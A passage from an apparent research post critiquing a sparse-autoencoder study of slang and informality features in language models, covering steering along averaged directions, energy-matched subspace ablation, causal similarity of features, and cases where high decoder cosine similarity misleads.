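This supports their view that the model's handling of informality extends beyond the core, but it also weakens the case that the core is special. The layer-20 set that steered English includes feature 115163, whose Δ in English is zero, but this feature promotes words like "gonna" and so could easily make English output casual. The set that steered Russian contains no feature that ranks in the top ten for both English and Hebrew, yet it gave a correlation of −0.77.

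These sets may overlap with the core, since a feature outside a language's top 20 can still be in its top 100. A cleaner test would steer only with features outside the core, at the same strengths and on the same prompts.

### An average tests one direction

Steering with v moves activations only along v. The span of ten decoder vectors normally has nine more dimensions perpendicular to v, which the experiment doesn't test. If the ten vectors are equally close, v accounts for only about 24% of their total squared length.

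The average can also succeed when most of the features do nothing. For small changes, the effect of steering is roughly α(g · v), where g is the direction in which the formality score rises fastest. Since the sum of the ten vectors has length 4.87,

g · v = (g · d₁ + … + g · d₁₀) / 4.87

Ten features with an effect of −0.1 each give the same total as one feature with an effect of −1 and nine with none. In the second case, steering at a strength of 150 would act like steering with the one useful feature at a strength of about 31. The study's results are compatible with either case.

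The steering evidence therefore supports the claim that the average direction affects formality. Supporting a claim about the whole subspace would also require intervening on the other directions in it.

### Removing the whole span

The most direct intervention deletes everything the span contributes to an activation. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the core, the new activation is

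h′ = h − QQᵀh

If the model relies on this subspace to produce informal language, deleting the subspace should make the model's casual text more formal or less fluent. It is important to test both formality and fluency, because any large enough deletion can damage the output.

A random span of ten dimensions would be too weak a control. In 3,584 dimensions, it contains about 0.3% of an activation's squared length on average. The core's span probably contains more on slang, since its features fire there, so deleting it would do more damage simply because it removes more. The control should therefore match the average squared length removed, often called the *energy*:

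E(Q) = E[ |QQᵀh|² ]

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used controls of this kind in *DecodeShare*, an ICML paper. They collected activations while language models generated answers to several kinds of question, found the main axes of variation, and kept those that each accounted for at least 0.1% of the variance for every kind of question. These axes made up a few percent of the activation space. The researchers then removed, during generation, the subspace the axes span and compared the damage with that from removing other subspaces matched in dimension and energy.

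Removing the shared span was much more harmful. In one comparison, removing 48 dimensions at layer 10 lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 percentage points across seven question sets, although accuracy rose on one of them. Removing a matched random span changed the average by 0.3 points. Accuracy also dropped when Shao and colleagues built the span without the task they tested it on. The equivalent test for slang would be to build a core from English and Hebrew and remove its span from Russian text.

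They match energy either by removing more dimensions or by raising the strength of the removal, which multiplies QQᵀh by a factor. Both methods have drawbacks. If the core's span held 3% of the activation's squared length and a random span held 0.3%, the random removal would need a factor of about 3.2. Any factor above 1 does more than delete the component, and a factor of 2 exactly reverses it. For slang, a better control would use directions along which the activations are already about as large as they are in the core's span, such as the span of ten equally active features unrelated to slang.

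When Shao and colleagues estimated the span from activations recorded while the model processed the prompt, removing it during generation had almost no effect (+0.2 points). The slang study likewise found its features while the model processed slang but steered while it generated text. Even if removing the core's span during generation did nothing, the core might still matter for understanding slang. Testing this would also require removing the span while the model processes the prompt and checking whether it still interprets a "sick" car as a good one.

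Shao and colleagues also restored the deleted component. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the span at layer 10 changed 449 answers. Restoring the component throughout generation recovered all 449, as expected, since this undoes the deletion. Restoring it for a single generation step recovered 86%, compared with 8% for a random vector inside the same span and 5% for a random subspace. The contrast was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a random subspace at the same layer recovered 50% of the answers.

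A component from a different correctly answered question, sometimes from another task, worked about as well as the original. The span therefore seems to carry something general about answering questions rather than the answer itself. A similar swap would be a strong test for slang. One could remove the core's span while the model writes casual Russian, then add back the component recorded while it wrote casual Hebrew. If the Russian became casual again, and a component from formal Hebrew didn't have this effect, the model would be using the same directions in much the same way for both languages.

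### Testing separate directions and single features

Some directions in the span may be irrelevant even if removing the whole span has a large effect. Shao and colleagues split a 32-dimensional shared subspace of Llama-2-7B into a 3-dimensional part and a 29-dimensional part. Removing all 32 dimensions lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 28.5%, and removing only the 29 lowered it to 27.3%. Removing only the other 3 gave an accuracy of 44.9%.

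For the slang core, one could steer along each of the ten perpendicular axes from the eigenvalue calculation, in both directions and at equal strength. But a single formality score limits what this can show. If formality responds linearly, steering along the part of g inside the span changes it, and steering in the nine directions perpendicular to that part has no effect. Several of the ten axes may still appear to work, because each overlaps somewhat with the one effective direction.

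A single score with a linear response can reveal at most one effective dimension in the span. Detecting more requires measuring several outcomes, such as separate ratings for profanity, exaggeration and friendliness, or the changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the ten features produced unrelated patterns of change, they would have little function in common, even if each made the text less formal. Nearly identical patterns would mean that the features share a function, but the model would hardly need a ten-dimensional subspace for it.

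Leaving out one feature at a time helps check whether a single feature is responsible for the effect of steering. Suppose every pair of the ten vectors has a cosine of 0.152 and formality responds only to the direction of the first. Each of the other nine would still have a small effect because it points partly in that direction. Leaving out the first feature would reduce the effect by about 37%, while leaving out any other would raise it by about 2%. If all ten features contribute equally, leaving out any one would change the effect by at most about 8%.

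GPT-4o-mini's ratings are so noisy that detecting an 8% change would take far more than 20 prompts. Steering with each feature alone would give larger differences and show whether any feature counteracts the others, which can't be seen from the average.

### Different directions with the same effect

Suvorikova and colleagues give a formula that shows when features with perpendicular decoder vectors share a function. Let F be the map from an activation a to the model's output. Removing feature j's contribution changes the output by

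eⱼ = F(a − hⱼdⱼ) − F(a)

They define the *causal similarity* of two features as the cosine between these changes, computed over all inputs:

E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E|eⱼ|² · E|eₖ|²)

Suppose the output depends linearly on the activation through a matrix J. Then eⱼ = −hⱼJdⱼ, and the numerator becomes E[hⱼhₖ](Jdⱼ · Jdₖ). Dividing by the two sizes gives their Proposition 2:

causal similarity = ρ(j, k) · cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

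Here ρ(j, k) is the activation similarity, and the other factor is the cosine between the decoder vectors after J converts them into changes in the output. If J maps two perpendicular vectors to the same change, that cosine is 1 and the causal similarity equals the activation similarity. Two slang features with perpendicular decoder vectors and an activation similarity of 0.5 could therefore have a causal similarity of 0.5.

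The formula also implies that features which never fire together on ordinary text have a causal similarity of zero there, even if they have the same decoder vector. A feature for slang praise and another for slang insults might be like this. Features with the same decoder vector would still be interchangeable for steering, because steering adds the decoder vectors whether or not the features are firing. For small pushes, how similarly two features steer the model depends only on cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ).

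For Gemma 2 9B, the formula is at best an approximation. More than 20 layers follow layer 20, and how they respond to a change depends on the text. When J varies with the input, Suvorikova and colleagues prove only an upper bound, which replaces ρ with a version weighted by how strongly the output responds to each feature. A change of length 100 may also be far too large for a linear approximation. For these reasons, it is better to measure the output changes directly.

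### When a close match does nothing

Conversely, a feature with the right direction may not have the right effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested this in a toy model whose true features were known. The model compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. The study trained two SAEs on the model's activations, one good and one deliberately poor, and matched each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature with the closest decoder vector, ignoring sign. It then presented each true feature alone, switched off the matching SAE feature and measured the change in the model's output.

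In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches failed completely because the SAE feature never fired when the true feature was present, so switching it off changed nothing. The abstract seems to be mistaken in saying that up to 77% of features that pass the usual test, a cosine of at least 0.90, fail in this way. The study identifies only one of the 17 as passing that test, with a cosine of 0.92, and its figures imply that only about 11% of matches in such an SAE pass. In a more tightly controlled repeat, 18 matches passed the cosine test, and 3 of those failed the causal test.

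The better evidence comes from the good SAE, where 2 of the 22 matches failed despite cosines above 0.999. The toy model stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. Because the matching ignored sign, it assigned the same SAE feature to both members of a pair, but that feature fired for only one of them. Adding a negative multiple of the feature's decoder vector could still produce the other member in the output.

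So a direction can steer the model toward a concept even if its SAE feature never fires on that concept. This can't happen in quite the same way with the slang core in English, Hebrew or Russian, because Kialy and colleagues selected features that fire on slang. It could happen in Japanese or Amharic, where they tested only steering. Checking whether the core fires on slang in those languages would show whether the model uses these features there or only responds when someone adds their average. A feature matched by cosine in a new SAE needs the same check.

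In real models, high cosine similarity is informative, but relying on it misses many causal links between features. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied how features in one layer of Pythia-160M affect features in the next. They looked for triples of a feature active before the layer, a feature added by the layer's MLP (a block that processes each token separately), and a resulting feature after the layer. They then removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the resulting feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

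Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, both earlier features had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with the resulting feature, and in 62.1% both were below 0.4. But among triples where the MLP feature's cosine with the resulting feature was at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect.

The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong cases and below 0.4 in 18.9%. The percentages for both models count triples, so an MLP feature that affects the same later feature in many contexts is counted many times.

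Some of the misses may also come from using the wrong vector. Whether the resulting feature fires depends on its encoder, but Droste and colleagues compared the earlier features with its *decoder* vector. Comparing them with its encoder row might recover some of the missing links. This comparison would also be useful for the slang core, since one core feature could affect whether another fires in a later layer even if their decoder vectors are completely dissimilar.
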